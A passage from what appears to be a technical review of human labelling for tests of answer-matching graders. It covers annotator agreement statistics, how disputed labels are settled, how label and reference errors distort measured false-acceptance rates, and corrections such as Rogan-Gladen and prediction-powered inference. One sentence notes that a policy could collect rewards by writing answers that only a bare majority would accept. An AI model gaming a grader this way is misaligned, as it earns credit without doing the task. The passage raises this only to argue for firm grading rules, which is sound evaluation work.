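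Written rules don't settle some of these cases. The endoscope answer comes from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose judges first rejected it and later accepted it. *PEDANTS* also labels it correct in its examples, but labels "a rock" incorrect where the reference is "a boulder", because a rock can be any size. An annotator who had read the rules could reasonably treat the two cases alike.

Extra information in an answer causes similar trouble. Bulian and colleagues report that raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS", because the addition also answers the question. On *Jeopardy!*, the judges first accepted "Martin Luther King in 'I Have a Dream'" as the source of a quotation, but reversed the ruling because King said those words in a different speech.

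An annotator who misses a swap in a word list has made a mistake and will change the label when it is pointed out. Ignorance can also cause mistakes, for example if an annotator doesn't know that Formicidae are ants. But two people who know all the relevant facts can still disagree about the endoscope, because their instructions don't settle the matter. One way to tell a mistake from this kind of disagreement is to show each annotator the other's reasons. If one of them withdraws the label, it was probably a mistake, and if neither does, they read the question or the rule differently.

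In Chandak and colleagues' work on GPQA Diamond, two annotators rated whether questions were worded specifically enough and whether they allowed only one answer. The annotators discussed the questions they disagreed on and changed their ratings when they reached a common view. But in such discussions, the less confident person may give way even when both readings are defensible.

### Agreement beyond chance

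Two annotators who label at random will agree some of the time, so the share of items on which they agree makes them look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators label 200 pairs of answers. Both say "match" on 150 and both say "no match" on 30. On 10 pairs only the first annotator says "match", and on another 10 only the second does. They agree on 180 of the 200 pairs, a rate of 0.90.

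Each annotator says "match" on 160 of the 200 pairs, or 80%. If they chose independently at those rates, both would say "match" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs and both would say "no match" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many pairs match.

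| Both say "match" | Both say "no match" | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 30 | 10 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 178 | 2 | 10 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Adversarial test sets often consist almost entirely of wrong answers, and on such a set kappa can be close to zero even if the annotators rarely disagree. A tester should therefore report raw agreement and the balance of labels along with kappa.

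Work on answer matching also uses two related measures, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha. Scott's pi calculates chance agreement from the average of the two annotators' rates. Chandak and colleagues prefer it because, for the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the annotators' rates move apart. In the 200-pair example, if all 20 disagreements went the same way, kappa would rise from 0.688 to 0.692 while pi stayed at 0.688. The difference is tiny here but grows when one annotator is much more lenient than the other. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some items.

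### How closely people agree about answers

| Source | Who was compared | What they labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | two to four raters per item | about 2,500 pairs of answers | all raters agree on over 88%; a random pair of ratings agrees 92% of the time; alpha 0.84 |
| Li, Mondal and colleagues | two paid annotators per item | 6,626 pairs of answers | annotators disagree on 12.1%; alpha 0.75 |
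| Chandak and colleagues | two of the paper's authors | answers to 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions | agreement between the two people is the highest in the comparison, with several language models close behind |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | two people | 200 answers on which two graders disagreed | they agree on 168, or 84% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o and each of two people | 1,000 answers | average kappa 0.93 |

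The 88% full agreement and 12.1% disagreement in the first two rows are not directly comparable. Most of Bulian and colleagues' multiply rated items had three raters, and three people are less likely to all agree than two. A random pair of their ratings disagreed 8% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 12.1%. Both studies left out answers that matched a reference exactly, so agreement across all the answers a grader receives would be higher.

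Some of the difference probably comes from working conditions. Li, Mondal and colleagues paid annotators $15 an hour and expected 300 judgements an hour, or 12 seconds each. Chandak and colleagues' annotators spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, which came with four responses. They also used web search and calculators.

The wording of the task matters too. Bulian and colleagues first asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and put the exact definition in the general instructions. Raters were often confused. The researchers had more success after they moved the definition into the question, and they avoided the word "equivalence".

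These percentages could reflect either slips or genuine differences in how annotators read the items. If every item had an obvious label but each rater slipped 4% of the time, three raters would fail to be unanimous on 11.5% of items, about what Bulian and colleagues found. Genuine differences of reading on about one item in eight could produce the same figure. To distinguish the two, a tester needs the annotators' reasons or many more votes per item, since a 97 to 3 split looks like slips and a 55 to 45 split doesn't.

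Chandak and colleagues made their comparison after most of the doubtful questions had been removed. A language model first removed MMLU-Pro questions that depend on seeing the options, leaving about 5,500 of 12,000. The two annotators then rated a sample of 800 and kept the 493 that both considered specific enough and limited to one right answer. On GPQA Diamond they kept 126 of 198. They still disagreed about some matches in the filtered sets.

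Huang and colleagues' kappa of 0.93 measures agreement between GPT-4o and people, but it also limits how much the two people can have disagreed with each other. With a kappa that high, GPT-4o's label differs from each person's on at most about 3.5% of items on average. Wherever the two people disagree, at least one of them also disagrees with GPT-4o, so they differed on at most about 7% of items. The items were mostly short mathematical answers, which leave little room for interpretation.

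### Why adversarial answers should be harder to label

A tester who looks for wrong answers that a grader accepts will also collect answers that are barely wrong or arguably right. In an invented example, writers produce 1,000 candidates that are meant to be wrong, of which 900 are clearly wrong and 100 are borderline. Annotators disagree about 2% of the clearly wrong candidates and 40% of the borderline ones, which is 58 candidates in total, or about 6%. If the grader accepts 2% of the clearly wrong candidates and half of the borderline ones, it accepts 68, and annotators would disagree about roughly 20 of those, or 30%. Annotators will disagree more often about the accepted answers than about the full set whenever graders and people find the same answers difficult.

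There is some evidence that annotators disagree more on examples selected to be hard for models. Aggarwal and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 16% of answers selected because two graders gave different verdicts, compared with 8% and 12.1% on less heavily selected answers elsewhere. The comparison is loose because Aggarwal and colleagues' answers were long mathematical expressions. Annotators also disagreed more often on Phang and colleagues' filtered test sets. In Adversarial NLI, annotators confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors in later rounds.

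Zhao, Shi and Shi likewise found that most of their system's remaining disagreements with the labels came from labelling problems or ambiguity. They drew 20 cases from each of four test sets, and a second author reviewed each classification. But the people who classified the cases had built the system and could see both the label and the system's verdict. Blind outside annotators might have blamed the system more often.

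A cleaner test would mix ordinary and adversarial answers and give them to the same annotators, without telling them which were which. Nobody seems to have run this test for an answer-matching grader.

### Ways to settle a label

Written rules fix how answers will be labelled before anyone has seen them. They also let the tester give the annotators and the grader the same instructions, so a difference between their judgements is more likely to be a mistake. But rules can't anticipate everything. Li, Mondal and colleagues showed their annotators all seven rules, with examples, and still got 12.1% disagreement. Language models don't always apply such rules reliably either. The researchers had GPT-4 generate examples and check its own judgements, then reviewed 300 of the examples, mainly ones about numbers. They changed 180 of the judgements and discarded another 65 examples as invalid.

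A majority vote corrects most careless mistakes. If each of three annotators makes one on 4% of items, the majority is wrong on only about 0.5%. Voting helps much less when annotators really do interpret an answer differently. If 60% of all possible annotators would say "match", a panel of three will reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. Bulian and colleagues took majority votes and broke their few ties at random. About 6,000 of the 8,565 items in their development data had only one rating, so no vote was possible on those.

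**Expert adjudication** is the best option when a dispute depends on a fact. *Jeopardy!* eventually accepted "Saint Petersburg" because Russia's capital moved during Kropotkin's lifetime, which few ordinary annotators would know. Experts also change their minds. Li, Mondal and colleagues collected 504 *Jeopardy!* answers whose original rulings were later reversed, half to correct and half to incorrect. They chose the answers because the rulings had been reversed, so the collection doesn't show how often expert judges are wrong. The researchers settled the 801 disagreements in their own data themselves. This makes the labels more consistent, but disputed labels then follow the reading of the people who wrote the rules.

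**Dropping disputed items** gives the cleanest labels, and it makes sense if the tester wants only errors that nobody can dispute. However, the test then no longer covers the kinds of answers people find difficult. Dropping items can also change the mix of subjects. After Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were vague or had several right answers, far fewer questions about law, psychology and history remained. A tester who drops items should at least report how many.

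### Tolerances that nobody wrote down

VerifierBench leaves out numerical answers with no clear tolerance, but the three prompts that Liu and colleagues published for step-by-step grading don't all use the same tolerance. Two accept values that match after appropriate rounding, and the third allows a difference of 1%.

| Reference | Candidate | Match after rounding to the reference's precision | Within 1% |
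|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.24 | yes | no |
| 100 | 100.6 | no | yes |

Liu and colleagues used disagreement between prompts to find difficult items. If they used these prompts, some items may have looked difficult only because the prompts' tolerances differed.

Annotators labelled an item "invalid" if the question or the reference was badly incomplete, and the main results count invalid items as wrong. But the prompt for general models includes the instruction that the reference is always correct and that the grader must never question it. A grader that follows this instruction may accept a candidate that matches a flawed reference, which is then scored as a false acceptance.

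Zhao, Shi and Shi start from the idea that many tolerances are unstated. If the reference answer is 1 + π, then 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Their AutoVerifier system writes each tolerance it infers into a rule that people can read and edit. Its language model decides the cases that the rules don't cover, so even ambiguous answers get a yes or a no. The inferred tolerances also reproduce the original annotators' conventions, so the system can agree closely with the labels even if those conventions are wrong.

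### Keeping the spread of votes

A tester can record how many people gave each label instead of choosing one. The main evidence for doing so comes from natural language inference, the task in Adversarial NLI. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings fitted two or more clusters better than one, so a single label would hide a difference between groups of readers. Collecting more ratings or giving people more context did not remove the disagreement.

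Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a larger collection, ChaosNLI, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They gathered 100 labels for each of more than 4,600 items. Models were almost always right on items where people agreed strongly, but little better than chance where people were divided. A low score on a test set with many items that people disagree about may therefore reflect the items more than the model.

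Guerdan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to model judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that forcing people to choose one rating is part of the problem. A person who finds two ratings reasonable has to pick one, and a model may pick differently for no important reason. They propose asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the new method.

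It is unclear how far this applies to answer matching. A reference answer leaves annotators much less room for interpretation than they have when judging what a sentence implies. But vague and partly correct answers restore some of it, and adversarial testers collect exactly those answers.

The argument for a firm rule is that a grader has to make a decision. In RLVR it must usually give a reward of 1 or 0, and on a benchmark it must either add a point or not, so knowing that 60% of people would accept an answer isn't enough to decide the grade. A rule such as "a date needs a day if the question asks when" is enough, and it applies equally to every model being compared. The rule may be somewhat arbitrary, as quiz rules are, but developers can learn it and testers can check it. Without a firm rule, a policy could also collect rewards by writing answers that only a bare majority of annotators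 would accept.

A tester can combine the two approaches by setting a rule, labeling every item under it, and keeping the individual votes. If most of a grader's errors are on items with unanimous votes, the grader has a problem, but if they are mostly on divided items, the rule probably needs another sentence.

### One disputed answer

In an example from Li, Mondal and colleagues, the question is how tall a giraffe can grow. The reference answer is "16–20 feet" and the candidate answer is "18 feet". Suppose five annotators judge whether the two match. Three say "match" because 18 lies within the range, and two say "no match". The grader accepts the answer.

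| How the tester settles the label | Label | The grader's "yes" is |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule from *PEDANTS*: the answer must be a range | no match | a false acceptance |
| Majority vote, 3 to 2 | match | correct |
| An expert who reads the question as asking for the maximum | no match | a false acceptance |
| Drop items without a unanimous vote | none | not counted |
| Keep the votes as shares | 60% match | 0.4 of an error |
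| Ask which verdicts are reasonable, and most people say both | either | correct |

If the grader had rejected the answer, that would have counted as a false rejection under the majority vote but as correct under the written rule. Because the choice of method can determine whether the grader was wrong, the tester should choose the method before seeing any of the grader's verdicts.

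## How label errors distort the measured error rate

Annotators make mistakes even when they agree on the rules. If an annotator mislabels a right answer as wrong and the grader correctly passes it, the test counts a false acceptance. Good graders pass most right answers, so a search for false acceptances also collects these labelling mistakes.

### Why labelling mistakes can outnumber grader errors

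Suppose a test contains 5,000 right answers and 5,000 wrong ones, and annotators mislabel 2% of each. The grader accepts 1% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones.

| Answers labelled "wrong" | Number | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 4,900 | 49 |
| Really right, but mislabelled | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 5,000 | 144 |

The measured false acceptance rate is 144 out of 5,000, or 2.9%, although the true rate is 1%. About two thirds of these 144 apparent errors are correct verdicts. A grader that never accepted a wrong answer would still have a measured rate of 1.9%. The measured false rejection rate also rises from 5% to 6.9%, because the grader rejects 99 of the 100 wrong answers that annotators labelled as right.

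The distortion depends on the proportion of answers that are right. The same annotators and grader would produce a measured false acceptance rate of 15.6% with 9,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, but 1.2% with those proportions reversed. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a diagnostic test against experts' readings. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable readings make a test look less accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on the experts' kappa and on how common the condition is.

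This calculation assumes that the annotators' mistakes and the grader's are independent once we know whether an answer is right. That is probably false, since both may accept an answer that is nearly right. Suppose annotators still mislabel 100 wrong answers as right, but 20 of them are among the 50 wrong answers that the grader accepts, instead of the one that independence would predict. Those 20 grader errors are not counted, because the grader's verdict matches the label. Shared mistakes therefore lower the measured error rate, while mistakes that only the annotators make usually raise it.

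### Rechecking only the flagged answers

An obvious fix is to have new annotators relabel the 144 flagged answers without seeing the first label or the grader's verdict. If they make no mistakes, they will find 95 label errors and 49 grader errors, which brings the measured error rate back to 1.0%.

The recheck works this well only if the grader's mistakes are independent of the label errors. If 20 of the grader's 50 errors are hidden because the labels contain the same mistakes, the recheck confirms only the other 30 and gives a rate of 0.6%. It can rule out apparent errors but never find new ones, so it tends to underestimate the grader's error rate. In medicine this method is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

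*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a recheck in which annotators' mistakes accounted for 4 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 1 of GPT-4o's 31. It cautions that nobody had checked the items on which the models agreed with the annotators, so any mistakes shared by both would have been missed.

A better design also rechecks a random sample of the unflagged answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a version of this design to test a new grader on 998 short answers. Annotators labelled all 167 answers on which the new grader disagreed with at least one of three other model-based graders, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. Each of the 233 was counted about 3.6 times in the results to account for the unlabelled answers.

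Finding shared mistakes this way still takes a lot of checking. In the example, about 4,700 answers are both labelled right and accepted. A random sample of 500 of them would contain only about two of the 20 shared mistakes.

### Panels of models as annotators

A panel of language models can label far more answers than people can, and a majority vote would cancel out most mistakes if the models made them independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged natural language inference items from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

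k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike, and weighting their votes by accuracy barely helped. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, though it treats annotators as interchangeable.

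Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority label on those items may be wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Judges' errors may be less correlated when they match a short answer to a reference, but Kohli did not test that task.

Newer models have the same problem in rubric grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two models that return only probabilities instead of text. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the two probability models, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% expected by chance. Some of this overlap could come from faulty human labels or from a scoring convention that the models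 share but the raters don't. Still, the overlap suggests that adding a discriminative grader to a panel of generative ones may not make the panel's errors much more independent.

A panel can also be too strict. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), one author and a panel of models labelled the same 500 translations from Pali. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors that the author found, but only 64.5% of the translations it flagged were errors by the author's labels.

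Statistics that need no labels are no substitute either. In Zhu's bank of constructed science answers, KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the set of answers could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the model's error rate stayed fixed.

### Wrong and incomplete references

Penfield Labs audited LoCoMo and found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One reference names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the car is called only "this beauty" in the conversation and "a red sports car" in the picture's caption. Another gives a Sunday where the conversation has "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the question attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

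If annotators only compare candidate answers with the reference, they will reject correct answers to the 99 questions whose reference answers are wrong, and so will a good grader. The test then shows no grader error, but the benchmark score is still wrong. A perfect memory system would score about 93.6% if the grader rejected all its answers to those questions.

Wrong references also undermine tests in which the tester alters the reference to make a wrong answer. If the correct answer is Saturday but the reference is Sunday, a tester who moves the reference back a day produces the correct answer. When the grader accepts it, the test wrongly records a false acceptance.

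Incomplete references cause a similar problem. Feng and colleagues took their 998 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset that labels answers by whether they agree with a list of references. Their annotators looked up the facts instead, and found that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were right, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. If a tester used the "incorrect" answers to measure false acceptances, a grader that judged every answer correctly would appear to have a false acceptance rate of about 30%.

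Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were right and had been marked wrong because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

### Correcting a benchmark score

Rogan and Gladen published the correction described earlier, (observed score − FA) / (1 − FA − FR), in 1978 for disease screening. It changes an observed score of 32% to 30% if both error rates are 5%, but to 26% if the grader's false acceptance rate is 10% for the particular model being tested.

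The correction matters most when scores are low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. GPT-5.4 had a false acceptance rate of 3.2% and a false rejection rate of 12.9%. With those rates, the formula corrects an observed 5% to about 2% but leaves 20% almost unchanged.

Mislabelled answers also do the most damage at low scores. The grader in the first example has true error rates of 1% and 5%, so a model with a true score of 5% gets an observed score of 5.7%. Correcting that with the distorted rates of 2.9% and 6.9% gives 3.1%.

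Sometimes the measured error rate can't be corrected. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked conversations for defects flagged none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no flags, the correction formula gives zero or less, whatever error rates are entered.

A corrected score also needs a wider confidence interval, because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

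[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + T² × FR(1 − FR)/m₁] / (1 − FA − FR)².

Here P is the observed score on n answers, T is the corrected score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled to measure the error rates. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples, but the following example leaves this adjustment out.

Suppose the grader marks 32% of 1,000 answers right, and people label another 200 answers from the same model, finding 140 wrong and 60 right. If the grader misjudges 5% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the corrected score is 30%, plus or minus 4.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of plus or minus 6.4 points. A less accurate grader may not be worth using. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven model judges was accurate enough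 to improve on human labels alone.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference takes the average difference between the grader's verdicts and the human labels on the labelled sample, and subtracts it from the observed score, without estimating FA and FR separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the one from Rogan and Gladen's formula.

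The disadvantage, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that the labelled sample must have the same share of right answers as the test. If the labelled answers come from a model that is right 70% of the time, a grader that misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones scores it at 68%, so the correction adds two points. The same grader scores a model that is right 30% of the time at 32%, and adding two points raises this to 34%, further from the true figure.

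### When errors reverse a comparison

Both corrections can fail if developers measure the grader's errors on one model and apply them to another. Fiedler tried several methods on the biology comparison in which Mistral Large had wrongly ranked Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemma 3 12B, which was actually 4.8 points ahead.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
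| Rogan and Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the wrong result look much stronger. The formula divides by 1 − FA − FR, which was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so small mistakes in the rates became large ones in the result. Only prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction, but its interval excluded the true lead.

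Mistral Large had no reference answers in this test. When both of a grader's error rates are 5%, the correction divides by 0.9, which increases the result by only about 11%. But if the grader's error rates differ between two models, the difference still matters when their scores are close. Fiedler recommends measuring both rates separately for each model before deciding whether the models can share a correction.

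Errors in one direction can also reverse comparisons between things other than models, such as rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is right. Feng and colleagues compared such rules using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between that probability and the label (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better.

Exact string matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. In one case, an adjusted rule lowered the model's stated confidence in a right answer from 1.00 to 0.72.

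| Label for this answer | Squared gap, stated confidence | Squared gap, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right (human) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Wrong (exact match) | 1.00 | 0.52 |

When a label wrongly rejects a correct answer, the rule that is less confident in that answer scores better, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The rules that Feng and colleagues selected scored 0.239 better than the stated confidence with exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse with human labels. A system that used these rules and answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers.

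The reversal is less certain on new data. On 144 answers to new questions, the selected rule was only 0.017 worse under human labels, and the interval included zero. Labels from the language models that Feng and colleagues tried as graders also favoured the same rule as human labels on the original answers overall, though not in every subset. But by the same arithmetic, labels from a grader whose errors are mostly false acceptances would favour the more confident rule.

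### What random and adversarial samples can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 wrong answers at random from a model's output, and the grader accepts none. If the grader's actual rate of accepting wrong answers were 1%, the chance of it accepting none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for wrong answers like these from the same model. If the sample leaves out the wrong answers that annotators tend to mistake for right ones, the bound won't cover mistakes that the grader shares with annotators.

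The bound is weaker if several answers come from the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which errors in checking eight answers to one question had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that. If false acceptances cluster as strongly, then by the formula Kohli used for judges, each group of eight counts as about 1.7 independent answers, so 300 answers count as about 64 and the bound rises to nearly 5%.

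If the grader rejects all 300 adversarial answers, the result puts no bound on its error rate for other answers, because the 300 are not a random sample of a larger group.

A single confirmed false acceptance in an adversarial set proves that the grader has a flaw, which a random sample of 300 could easily miss. But the share of adversarial answers that a grader accepts can't serve as FA in the correction formula. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about samples chosen for convenience. If the most widely seen posts are also the hardest to classify, error rates from such a sample will make the corrected figure wrong.
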